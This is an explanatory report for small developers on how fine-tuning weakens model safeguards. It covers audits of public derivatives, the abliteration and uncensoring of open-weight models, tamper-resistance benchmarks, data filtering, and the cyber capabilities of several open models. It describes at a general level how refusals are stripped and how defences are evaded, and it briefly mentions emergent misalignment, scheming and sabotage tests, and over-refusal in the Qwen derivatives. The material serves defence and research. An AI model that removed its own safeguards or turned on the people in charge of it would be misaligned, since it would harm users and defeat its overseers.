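Narrow training may strengthen a bad character that the model already contains rather than teach it a new one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a model that gave misaligned answers 27.7 per cent of the time after narrow training. When the researchers blocked a small set of internal directions throughout that training, the rate was zero. Blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the first set of directions to a model without the narrow training also made it misbehave.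 Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal numbers before training partly predict how it will behave afterwards.

Other evidence makes the effect look less solid. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers made models misbehave, and a few good examples then seemed to cure them almost at once. This quick cure depended largely on the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the same models could switch back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They concluded that at least some reported misalignment may come from quirks of the data. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, the insecure-code dataset produced, on average, no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most researchers use, though it did increase discrimination on the longer test.

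For the furniture company, this is probably a smaller risk than weaker refusals. It would be more serious if the support archive contained many examples of agents misleading customers about refunds, because training on bad advice is one known cause.

### An audit of models that people actually published

Researchers made all the models described so far for their own experiments. Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, instead tested derivatives that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. Their November 2026 paper, *Safety Direction Adapter*, mainly presents a patch for restoring refusals, but it also contains one of the few audits of public derivatives that use the same tests for every model.

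They began with 2,688 derivatives of four small models, filtered them by documentation using software, and chose a varied shortlist by hand. The main results cover eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four of Qwen3-1.7B. Smaller checks cover four derivatives of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The shortlist favours well-documented models, so its averages don't describe Hugging Face as a whole.

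The audit uses 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. Han and Takahashi used about 40 per cent of the prompts for scoring and the rest to build the patch. They grouped the benchmarks into four axes: safety (harmful requests and attempts to trick the model), cyber (help with attacks on computers), over-refusal (harmless requests that look suspicious) and general ability (knowledge and reasoning). Three language models judged each answer by majority vote.

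Each axis is scored out of 100, and higher is better. A safety score, for example, is 100 minus the percentage of harmful prompts that succeed, averaged over the five safety benchmarks. The table shows the instruct model's score minus the derivative's, so a positive number means the derivative did worse.

| Llama-3.2-1B family | Safety | Cyber | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
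| Pre-instruct base model | +17.5 | +34.5 | −3.5 | +13.5 |
| Aegis (content-safety data) | +14.2 | +29.9 | +0.8 | +12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (function calling) | +5.7 | −4.3 | +1.7 | +12.0 |
| code-instruct (programming) | +3.1 | +2.1 | −12.6 | +12.4 |
| CyberXP (threat assessment) | +2.0 | −16.2 | −10.3 | +9.9 |
| Abliterated (refusals removed) | +1.9 | −0.7 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| APIGen (function calling) | +1.1 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +8.7 |
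| Vikhr (general instructions) | −6.2 | −11.6 | +0.5 | +5.4 |
| Mean of all eight | +4.9 | +4.8 | −2.6 | +9.5 |

The mean safety loss of 4.9 points includes the base model, which was not fine-tuned and has no refusals to lose. Without it, the mean safety loss is about 3.1 points, and the mean cyber loss falls from 4.8 points to about 0.6.

Aegis may not belong in the average either. It scored 14 points lower on safety and 30 lower on cyber, even though its developer trained it on a content-safety dataset. The developer probably started from the base model, in which case Aegis never had Meta's refusals. Han and Takahashi found that, in the layer they examined, the weights of Aegis differ from the instruct model's by 18.3 per cent, the same amount as the base model's. This is also true of code-instruct, which was probably built from the base model too, while the other derivatives differ by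 less than 4 per cent.

The printed answers support the same conclusion. When the testers asked Aegis for a cartoon character's birthday, it replied with a question about the next full moon, much as a base model might. The five models other than these three lost an average of 0.9 points on safety and gained 5.6 points on cyber.

Vikhr was the only model to improve on safety, though both Vikhr and CyberXP improved on the average of the four axes. Unlike the Kent models, CyberXP became less likely to help with attacks, even though its developer also trained it on security data. Differences in the content of the two datasets presumably explain much of this.

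### What the audit's safety score misses

The strangest row is Abliterated, a model deliberately edited to stop refusing. It scored only 1.9 points worse than the original on safety and slightly better on cyber. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, one labelled "Uncensored" even scored 3.8 points safer than its instruct model. Either the developers did a poor job of removing refusals or the score doesn't capture the change very well.

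There is some evidence for both. The internal direction that Han and Takahashi associate with refusal was practically the same in Abliterated as in the instruct model, so the edit may not have worked well. The audit also gave every model a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests politely. This made the comparison fair, but it could bring back refusals that the model wouldn't produce under its normal settings. Someone who downloads an uncensored model is unlikely to add such a prompt.

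A low safety score before fine-tuning also leaves less room to detect a loss. The Llama instruct model started at only 55.8, so by this measure it already failed on nearly half the prompts. Cao and colleagues, who used plain harmful requests and different judges, found that a larger Llama instruct model fulfilled 0.7 per cent of those requests.

The judges were unreliable. All three agreed on only 22.4 per cent of answers from models with the patch applied, while Cao and colleagues' two judges agreed on 98.7 per cent of answers from models with adapters. Some labels were plainly wrong, such as one that marked an answer from Vikhr as a successful attack although it began by apologising and declining. On one benchmark, the judges were also told to count any answer without a clear refusal as a successful attack, so a model that went off topic could look dangerous. Han and Takahashi treat the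 exact point values as directional only. A difference of 2 points on this scale probably means very little.

### The Qwen models refused too much

In the Qwen3-1.7B group, the average safety score improved by only 0.7 points. Over-refusal got worse in all four derivatives, by an average of 20.1 points. The original model answered about 46 per cent of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests, while its derivatives answered about 26 per cent on average.

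A model that refuses nearly everything will do well on a safety benchmark, but a company couldn't sell it. The clearest case of safety scores rising along with over-refusal is a model that its developers had trained to use software tools, with penalties for refusing. It scored 18.5 points better on safety and 29.7 points worse on over-refusal. When asked for a cartoon character's birthday, it said it couldn't provide that information.

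One of the four, DynaGuard, is a guard model, so its refusals of harmless questions may just reflect a test that doesn't suit it. Sushi-Coder, tuned for competitive programming, did worse on everything, including by 13.5 points on safety and 15.8 on cyber.

The larger models didn't show a simple pattern either. On average, the 8-billion-parameter Llama derivatives gained 1.4 points on safety but lost 8.4 on cyber. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen derivatives lost 2.3 points on safety and hardly changed on cyber. LeetCoder, an 8-billion-parameter model tuned on programming puzzles, lost 13.3 points on safety and 14.9 on cyber. Its results, together with those of Sushi-Coder and the Code-Alpaca runs, suggest that harmless programming data deserve more suspicion than they usually get.

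### How general and how large the loss is

The audit covers 20 models besides the official instruct versions. Ten are poor evidence about accidental loss, because they are the Llama base model, guard models, models whose makers wanted fewer refusals, or models trained on conversations labelled harmful. The other ten seem to have been made for ordinary purposes, and eight of these scored lower on safety than the instruct model, by between 1 and 14 points, while two scored higher. The median was a loss of about 3.6 points. With so few models and such noisy judges, this is weak evidence that the typical loss is small, but fairly good evidence that the loss varies a great deal.

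The controlled experiments found much larger effects. Adapters that weakened Llama-3.1-8B's refusals raised its harmful compliance rate from 0.7 per cent to between 34 and 59 per cent. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2.1 per cent to between 13 and 22 per cent. Training all the weights did more damage than training adapters, raising the Llama model's rate to between 54 and 84 per cent.

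These results conflict less than they seem to. Several of the public derivatives are built for narrow tasks such as calling functions, and Cao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on narrow tasks usually does little harm. The audit's system prompt and low starting scores would also shrink any loss. For a developer who wants to know whether a model has become more willing to fulfil plain harmful requests, the controlled experiments are the better guide, because their before-and-after comparison is much cleaner.

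Training on varied, open-ended answers causes accidental safety loss often enough that a small developer should expect it. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the loss can easily reach tens of percentage points. However, some harmless datasets barely affect some models' safety, and a few public derivatives became more cautious.

The furniture company's 5,000 conversations cover a narrow subject, like a set of maths problems, but the replies are open-ended and nearly always helpful, like Alpaca's. Using a small dataset wouldn't offer much protection. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, Cao and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose by 22 points in total, 9 of them within the first 200 examples, an eighth of the training. The company can't reliably tell from its data how safe its model will be. Other people's model cards won't help much either, since Han and Takahashi found that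 the safety notes on them were a poor guide to the scores.

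## Deliberate removal of safeguards, and whether original developers can prevent it

Some developers deliberately produce safeguard-removed models, which are derivatives that no longer refuse harmful requests. Hosting sites usually label these "uncensored" or "abliterated". Developers generally either fine-tune a model on answers that never refuse or edit its weights directly, a method called abliteration. Abliteration grew out of a 2024 discovery by Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses.

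Safeguards are cheap to remove. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a Drexel University study, describes a team that stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, using 2024 technology. Automated tools have since made this easier. Schwartz, of the security company Alice, told NPR that the work used to require a senior data scientist, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it.

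### Counting safeguard-removed models

In May 2026, NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker puts the number of models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (after the program Heretic) at more than 6,500 in July 2026. The Drexel study had already found 8,608 repositories (pages from which people download a model's files) in 2025, but it searched repository names, tags and model cards for a longer list of keywords.

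The Drexel search was much broader, so these figures don't mean that the number fell between 2025 and 2026. Its keywords included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", which a developer might use for a model whose refusals are intact. A model card warning about "unsafe" answers could match too. But a keyword search misses any model whose name and description don't suggest that its safeguards were removed. One model can also appear in several repositories, because people upload copies at different levels of quantization. NPR's comparison is the best evidence of growth because it follows a single label over time, though some of the tenfold rise may come from the label becoming fashionable among developers.

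*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified uncensored models by their links to other models and datasets instead of by their labels. The researchers drew a graph of 17,104 language models on Hugging Face and the datasets connected with them. A link might represent fine-tuning one model to make another, merging two models, or training a model on a dataset. Starting from 1,218 models already known to be uncensored and 171 labelled datasets, a neural network used the links to infer the status of the rest. For example, a model that has an uncensored parent and was trained on a dataset of harmful answers is probably uncensored too.

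This method identified 11,598 uncensored models. Lin and colleagues tested a random sample of 84, and all of them were uncensored, so probably fewer than about 3.5 per cent of the 11,598 were misidentified. However, they call a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards for any reason. The most downloaded model they mention, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that never had safeguards. The figure of 11,598 therefore overstates how often people deliberately remove safeguards, and it is hard to say by how much.

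The model card for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, one of the derivatives in the study, didn't say whether the model had any safeguards, but it named a training dataset known to contain harmful content. Before building on somebody else's derivative, the furniture company should check its parent model and training data as well as its name.

### What the labels say about behaviour

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 of the modified models on requests for such things as election disinformation, instructions for crimes and ways to evade regulations. They fulfilled 80.0 per cent of the requests on average, against 19.2 per cent for unmodified models. So the labels usually do indicate weakened safeguards. The abliterated model in Han and Takahashi's audit, whose safety score hardly changed, looks like an exception, or the system prompt they added may explain its score. Even the unmodified models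 fulfilled nearly one in five of the requests in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*.

Model size made little difference to compliance, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion. At four bits per weight, a 14-billion-parameter model takes up about 7 gigabytes, so it fits on many graphics cards sold for games. But compliance rates don't measure ability. A small model that agrees to write a computer virus may write one that doesn't work, and the gap between compliance and ability is probably widest for the most dangerous requests.

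### Downloads, users and crime

The top 5 per cent of providers in the Drexel data accounted for over 60 per cent of downloads. It is much harder to estimate how many people use these models, because Hugging Face counts downloads per repository and doesn't publish figures per person. Somebody who runs a model on a new cloud machine every morning adds a download each time, while an application with thousands of customers may need only one. Some repositories also hide their download counts, and Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they studied had spread to five other hosting platforms, whose downloads don't appear in Hugging Face's figures.

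Counting use through online services doesn't help much either. The Drexel study found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Most use of uncensored models probably happens on machines that people own or rent, where nobody else sees the requests.

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of use by examining applications. Of 188 web-based AI applications from seven online directories, 52 ran on uncensored models. One of these, Muah.AI, reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. Another 229 open-source applications on the code-sharing site GitHub used uncensored models, mostly for chat. The researchers also found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums, where experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the chatbots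 that criminals sell to each other.

This shows that criminals use safeguard-removed models, but not how much crime results. The study's categories of malicious use include erotic role-play and storytelling, much of which is legal between adults, although some applications involved sexual material about children. Thirty-two listings are few compared with 11,598 models, but forum posts show only what criminals choose to discuss there. NPR's evidence is also anecdotal. In one case, a forum user wanted help making scam calls, and another recommended Heretic.

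None of these sources estimates how many scams or attacks would have failed without a safeguard-removed model, and the harm can't be worked out without that estimate. A keyword count can show that removal has become common and easy, which is enough reason to examine prevention.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Ordinary safety training makes a model refuse with the weights it has now. If *θ* stands for all those weights, an attacker's extra training turns them into new weights, *A*(*θ*), and nothing in the ordinary process controls how the model behaves with those. In its simplest form, tamper-resistant training adds the attacker's result to the quantity that the developer tries to make as small as possible:

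*L*(useful, *θ*) + *λ* × *L*(harm, *A*(*θ*))

The first term penalizes poor answers to ordinary requests. The second penalizes how harmful the model becomes after a simulated attack, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The developer runs a short attack on a copy of the model, measures the damage, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack does less damage, repeating this cycle many times.

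A related method, circuit breaking, works on the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads. It trains the model to keep those numbers the same for harmless text, but to make them point in a direction unrelated to the original one for harmful text. If this works, the model can't process a harmful request coherently, however its reply would have begun.

The weak point of training a model to resist tampering is the set of attacks simulated during training. A developer can simulate only the attacks it has thought of, and only for a short time, while an attacker can try a different kind or keep going for longer. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have so far trained models against only narrow classes of tampering.

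### Breaking 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Two of the attacks simply fine-tuned the model on harmless data. For each model and attack, software tried 40 settings. The team kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

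That last condition matters because an attack can appear to succeed while damaging the model so badly that it might agree to anything but would be little use to a criminal. Without the condition, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test from 59 to 18 per cent.

The team scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for models that complied and gave specific, convincing answers. Under the worst attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74, and those with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defence scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger size didn't protect Llama 3 in a smaller trial, where the same attack took the 70-billion-parameter version to 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

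The defences achieved little. One, called TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model got only about 18 per cent on the knowledge test before anyone attacked it, against about 45 per cent for the undefended model, though some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. No company would want to build a product on the defended model. The team also applied seven defences to three models themselves, but none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

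Results were more encouraging when attacks were much weaker than a real one. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster to resist an attack limited to 64 training steps, with only 2 per cent of its data harmful. The harm score for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score for the Llama 3 base model fell only to 0.41. Another defence, CRL, made no difference to deliberate attacks on average, but it reduced the harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

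A defence that fails against a determined attacker might still help a careless or unlucky small developer, because accidentally training on some harmful data is much like a weak attack. If 100 of the furniture company's 5,000 support conversations contained something harmful, for example, that would be 2 per cent of its data. The original developer would have to apply the defence before release, though, and accept some loss of ability in the model.

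*TamperBench* tests refusals, so it doesn't show what happens to a model that never learned the dangerous material. Most of the models it tests are also small by current standards, and the tests on larger ones covered only two models and two kinds of attack. Still, the larger models did no better, so there is little reason to expect a much larger model's refusals to be harder to remove.

In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Saad Hossain, who led the study, said that today's defences don't seem strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe whoever modifies it. If the three-person company publishes its furniture assistant, it can't promise that other people's copies will keep refusing, and it shouldn't sign a contract that says they will.

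### Why claims of durability mislead

Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each attack because an attack's success can depend on small choices, such as how far each training step moves the weights. A researcher who tests a new defence with one badly chosen setting may see the attack fail and conclude that the defence works. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined several such cases in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They warn that these defences are extremely difficult even to test, and that the results can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. They want researchers to limit their claims to narrow, clearly defined threats that they have tested thoroughly.

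Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But when outside researchers attack the same kinds of defence, they find that the best ones last only several hundred training steps. Someone able to run a few hundred steps can nearly always run a few thousand.

When a model card describes a model's safeguards as tamper-resistant, a small developer should find out who ran the attacks, which kinds they tried and how many settings they used. If the card doesn't say, it is safest to assume that the model's refusals are about as fragile as any other model's.

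### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has held up better under attack. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text about topics related to biological weapons.

Their filter had two stages. Software first searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". Over 90 per cent of the documents had too few matches to be flagged and went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and reject only those that seemed dangerous. For most of the training, however, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the total, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They used the classifier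 in only one of their two filtered versions, during the last phase of training.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, the model had to judge each answer separately, without seeing the other options.

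On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, with no measurable loss of general knowledge. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about it. This took around 17 hours on two powerful GPUs, which would cost very roughly $100 to rent. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best defences that developers add after pre-training.

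O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. The filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is probably the study's most useful result for someone who adapts models. The furniture company could damage its model's refusals without knowing it, but training on conversations about furniture won't teach the model virology.

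Filtering helps less when the model can look things up. The filtered models answered well when given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking could prevent this on its own, but no defence survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without the model. A model might still help, though, by explaining a paper that the reader couldn't follow. A small developer who connects a filtered model to web search should expect to lose part of the protection.

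Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. When other researchers filtered out toxic or generally harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because bad behaviour, unlike a scientific fact, doesn't depend on a small set of precise documents.

It isn't clear how far the biology result extends. The models were small and had not been trained as chat assistants, and the tests used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from making a weapon. Casper and colleagues report that a different attempt at filtering, for OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective. They conclude that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but not for narrow topics within them.

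An attacker's main cost may be data. The research dataset behind these experiments, along with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make, and text that would really help somebody build a weapon should be harder to assemble. But once anyone has published such a dataset, the next attacker pays only for computing.

For a startup that trains its own model, filtering looks affordable. The full run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or some 2,900 GPU-hours, which would cost perhaps $10,000 at a few dollars per GPU-hour. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing that went into training. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code, so a small team wouldn't have to design everything itself, though it would need its own lists and expert-labelled examples for any subject other than biology.

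### Cutting hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Information about hacking is harder to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A programmer who understands how a memory error lets an intruder into a system also knows what to repair. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open question, and the Chinese developer Moonshot published relevant figures in October 2026.

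*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company also trained a version without the cuts, then gave the models an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
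| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But they removed only a sixth of the roughly 57 percentage points that the new model would otherwise have gained over the old one, so the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Anyone who found it inadequate could download DeepSeek's model instead.

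Moonshot's method also differs from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The model therefore probably retained whatever the base had learned about attacks during pre-training, and more training might recover the missing skill fairly easily. The experiment is still valuable, because few companies measure the effect of such a cut by training the same model with and without it.

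The lost skills were also separate from the refusals. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, and by 11 November Stokel-Walker had found someone on Hugging Face advertising an "unrestricted" version. Refusals had also done little to restrict Kimi K3. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government testers in Britain and the United States found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

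Few small developers will run Kimi K3.1 Pro themselves. Its predecessor has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. A startup that pays another company to host the model automatically gets the reduction in hacking skills, but the remaining skills are strong enough that the startup should limit what the model can do. For instance, if the model can run code on the startup's servers, the startup should confine that code to an isolated machine.

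### GLM-5.3 and a two-week delay

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities and delayed its release instead of reducing its skills. In August 2026, the company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the 320-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

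In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3's safeguards for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The difference partly reflects how the models are released, since Anthropic serves Claude from its own systems and can put filters around it. Anthropic also competes with GLM-5.3's developer. Even so, safeguards that fail at least 64 per cent of the time give small developers who build on the model very little of the protection they would hope to inherit.

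Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on known browser vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the result as 50 successes in 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Stokel-Walker also reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests, once the researchers had removed its restrictions.

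Blanco also relays an objection from Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims seldom know which model an attacker used. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model's skills can also help defenders.

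A two-week delay can help partners who have access to the model during it to repair their own systems. It doesn't strengthen the refusals in the weights, and the software that small companies run may take months to patch. A small developer building on GLM-5.3 should treat the model as having almost no safeguards against a user who tries to get round them. A developer that serves the model to the public will need its own filter from the first day.

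### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models in three ways before publishing their weights. Its own staff examined what the models knew about dangerous subjects and whether they could use that knowledge. They also gave the models harmful requests in 17 languages, using text, images and sound, alongside harmless requests that looked similar.

Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI studied how the models treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to get the models to give dangerous help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage, in which a model works against the people in charge of it.

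The company also fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous they could become, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. This tests the model an attacker would eventually have, so it is a much better guide to the risk of publishing weights than counting refusals.

Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This is a reasonable test for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every developer uses this test, each release raises the level of risk that the next one is allowed to match. Thinking Machines published its assessment on 31 July 2026, a few weeks before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. A company making the same comparison for hacking in September would have had a much easier standard to meet. Thinking Machines does say that staying within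 the existing frontier isn't sufficient, and it considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

The company recommends releasing more dangerous models in stages. People might first use a model through a monitored online service, then fine-tune it on the original developer's computers, and vetted defenders might get early access. At each stage, the original developer can still see misuse and withdraw the model. Small developers would have to wait for the weights, and until then they would depend on a service that the original developer could change or close.

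Thinking Machines did far more testing than a small team could afford, and anyone who downloads Inkling benefits from it. A developer choosing between two similar models has good reason to prefer one whose maker has published a worst-case fine-tuning study. However, the results for ordinary refusals apply only to Inkling as Thinking Machines released it, so the furniture company will have to test those refusals again after training the model on 5,000 support conversations.

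## What small developers do about safety today

Evidence on whether small developers test their models again after fine-tuning is indirect, because no researcher has watched a representative sample of them at work. It comes from developers' model cards, interviews and surveys, and the technical reports that some companies publish with a model. These sources can give quite different impressions of the same person. A hobbyist may try 50 harmful requests on a model without mentioning it on the card, or paste in a paragraph about risks without trying any.

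### What model cards disclose

*Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, examined Hugging Face as it stood on 15 June 2024. Of about 700,000 repositories, it included the 456,545 that anyone could inspect and that held a usable model. The researchers used software to check whether developers had filled in two sections of the model card, one on evaluation and one on bias, risks and limitations. They didn't count placeholder text such as "More information needed", which some training tools insert automatically.

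Individuals had uploaded 87.6 per cent of the models. Only 15.9 per cent of the models had an evaluation, and 2.2 per cent, or about 10,000, had something on risks or limitations. That rate may well be higher among models that people rely on, because many uploads are experiments, and applications on the site used only 5.5 per cent of the models. The count also includes models that transcribe speech or play games, which cannot give instructions for making a bomb.

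Earlier research by Hugging Face, which Chakraborti and colleagues cite, found that people considered the risks section the longest and hardest part of a model card to complete. Guides to writing model cards usually divide the work between developers, specialists in social effects and managers, but a hobbyist has to do all three jobs alone.

Developers who published an evaluation were also more likely to write about risks. Chakraborti and colleagues studied about 7,000 models with known size and public training data, adjusting for factors such as popularity, age and team size. The odds of a risk section were about 2.5 times as high for models with an evaluation. Larger teams were also more likely to include one. Whether a model was for medicine or for writing code, for example, made no clear difference.

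The study then looked at 789 of these models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six public tests, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. Models that scored one standard deviation higher had 53 per cent lower odds of having any risk documentation. Fewer than 70 of the 789 had any, so this estimate is rough, and it doesn't prove that competition makes developers careless. But a ranking based on test scores gives a developer with limited time little reason to document risks.

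Han and Takahashi made a narrower count in January 2026, while choosing models for their audit. They started with 2,688 small derivatives, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and used a keyword search to keep the 1,298 whose model cards contained certain terms about fine-tuning or safety. They then used a language model as a judge to check whether each card documented four things. They did the same for derivatives of two larger models.

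| The card documents | 1–2B models (2,688) | Llama-3.1-8B (3,353) | Qwen3.5-27B (132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 39.7% | 56.0% | 76.5% |
| The training method | 39.4% | 62.2% | 79.5% |
| The dataset | 13.5% | 24.3% | 43.2% |
| Any safety intent or measure | 5.5% | 9.7% | 9.1% |

The 5.5 per cent, or 147 models, overstates how many developers tried to make a model safer, because it also counts cards announcing that the developer removed the refusals. Han and Takahashi studied 19 derivatives closely. Eleven have a safety note on their cards, and six of those eleven were trained or edited to refuse less. The proportion among all 147 is probably different, because Han and Takahashi favoured variety when choosing the 19.

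The figure could easily understate how much testing happens, since developers may test a model for safety without mentioning it on the model card. The difference between 2.2 and 5.5 per cent isn't evidence of progress, because the two studies counted different kinds of model and addressed different questions.

About six in seven model cards for the smallest models don't document any training data, which makes it hard for the furniture company to check what a derivative was trained on before building on it. The parent model is easier to find because Hugging Face has a tag for it, which Han and Takahashi used to collect these derivatives.

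### What developers say they do

Developers describe much more safety work in interviews than on model cards. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on existing models and surveyed another 86. Only five of the interviewees worked for small organisations, while seven worked for large ones, three for medium-sized ones and one on open-source software.

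Fourteen of the 16 tested for failures of some kind, and 11 adjusted their model or software until the results improved. Seven filtered inputs or outputs, one of them with Llama Guard, Meta's free guard model. The tests varied widely. One person picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers seemed safe, while others combined automatic grading with human review.

Fewer had looked into the risks before choosing a model. Five had studied information about the model, and three had examined the data. Half relied partly on the reputation of whoever supplied their models, data or services. The open-source developer said that many people choose Meta and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". But Meta's reputation is based on its models before anyone else fine-tunes them.

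The survey asked how often people did each practice, on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a priority). Testing for bad model behaviour averaged 3.22 and testing for misuse 2.94. Collecting feedback from users about failures averaged lowest, at 2.86, and 13 per cent of respondents never did it. In the interviews, several open-source developers described releasing software "as is" and seldom going back to read the feedback.

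Gao and colleagues compared these concerns with 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. Irresponsible or unintended use played a part in 31 per cent of the incidents and malicious use in 28 per cent, with some incidents counted under both. But the survey respondents rated irresponsible use the least important of eight concerns, and only five or six of the interviewees raised either kind of misuse.

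The researchers conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse. They may be right, but their evidence is fairly thin. Respondents still rated the importance of irresponsible use at 4.21 out of 5, compared with 4.56 for the top concern. The database also draws on news coverage and includes failures of self-driving cars, so it can't show how often people misuse a small company's chatbot.

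Hobbyists barely appear in that study. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who make and share image models. Seventeen of them had other full-time jobs. One was a hair designer whose model draws Afro hair textures, and another was a physiotherapist who makes educational pictures. All 19 start from models that other people trained, and they often combine several.

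Their safety checks are almost entirely manual. They remove training pictures that look illegal, test their models with lists of prompts that include forbidden words, and show unfinished models to friends. Most belong to groups on the chat service Discord, where one creator had about 50 people to look for errors.

These groups protect their own members better than they protect the public. Their rules mainly require members to give credit and not copy each other's work. They didn't strictly enforce rules against models that produce explicit and harmful images unless a member was affected.

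Image models are an imperfect guide to language models, because a dangerous answer can be harder to recognize than an obscene picture and may take a chemist to spot. But the creators' reasons for not doing more have little to do with pictures, and many also appear in the broader developer study.

### What stops them

A creator who combines four other people's models may not know what went into any of them, and can't control what users type. One creator told Kang and colleagues that he was responsible for making his model safely and ethically, and that users were responsible for how they used it. Another had found pornographic images made with his model without his consent, and had no way to trace how people were using it.

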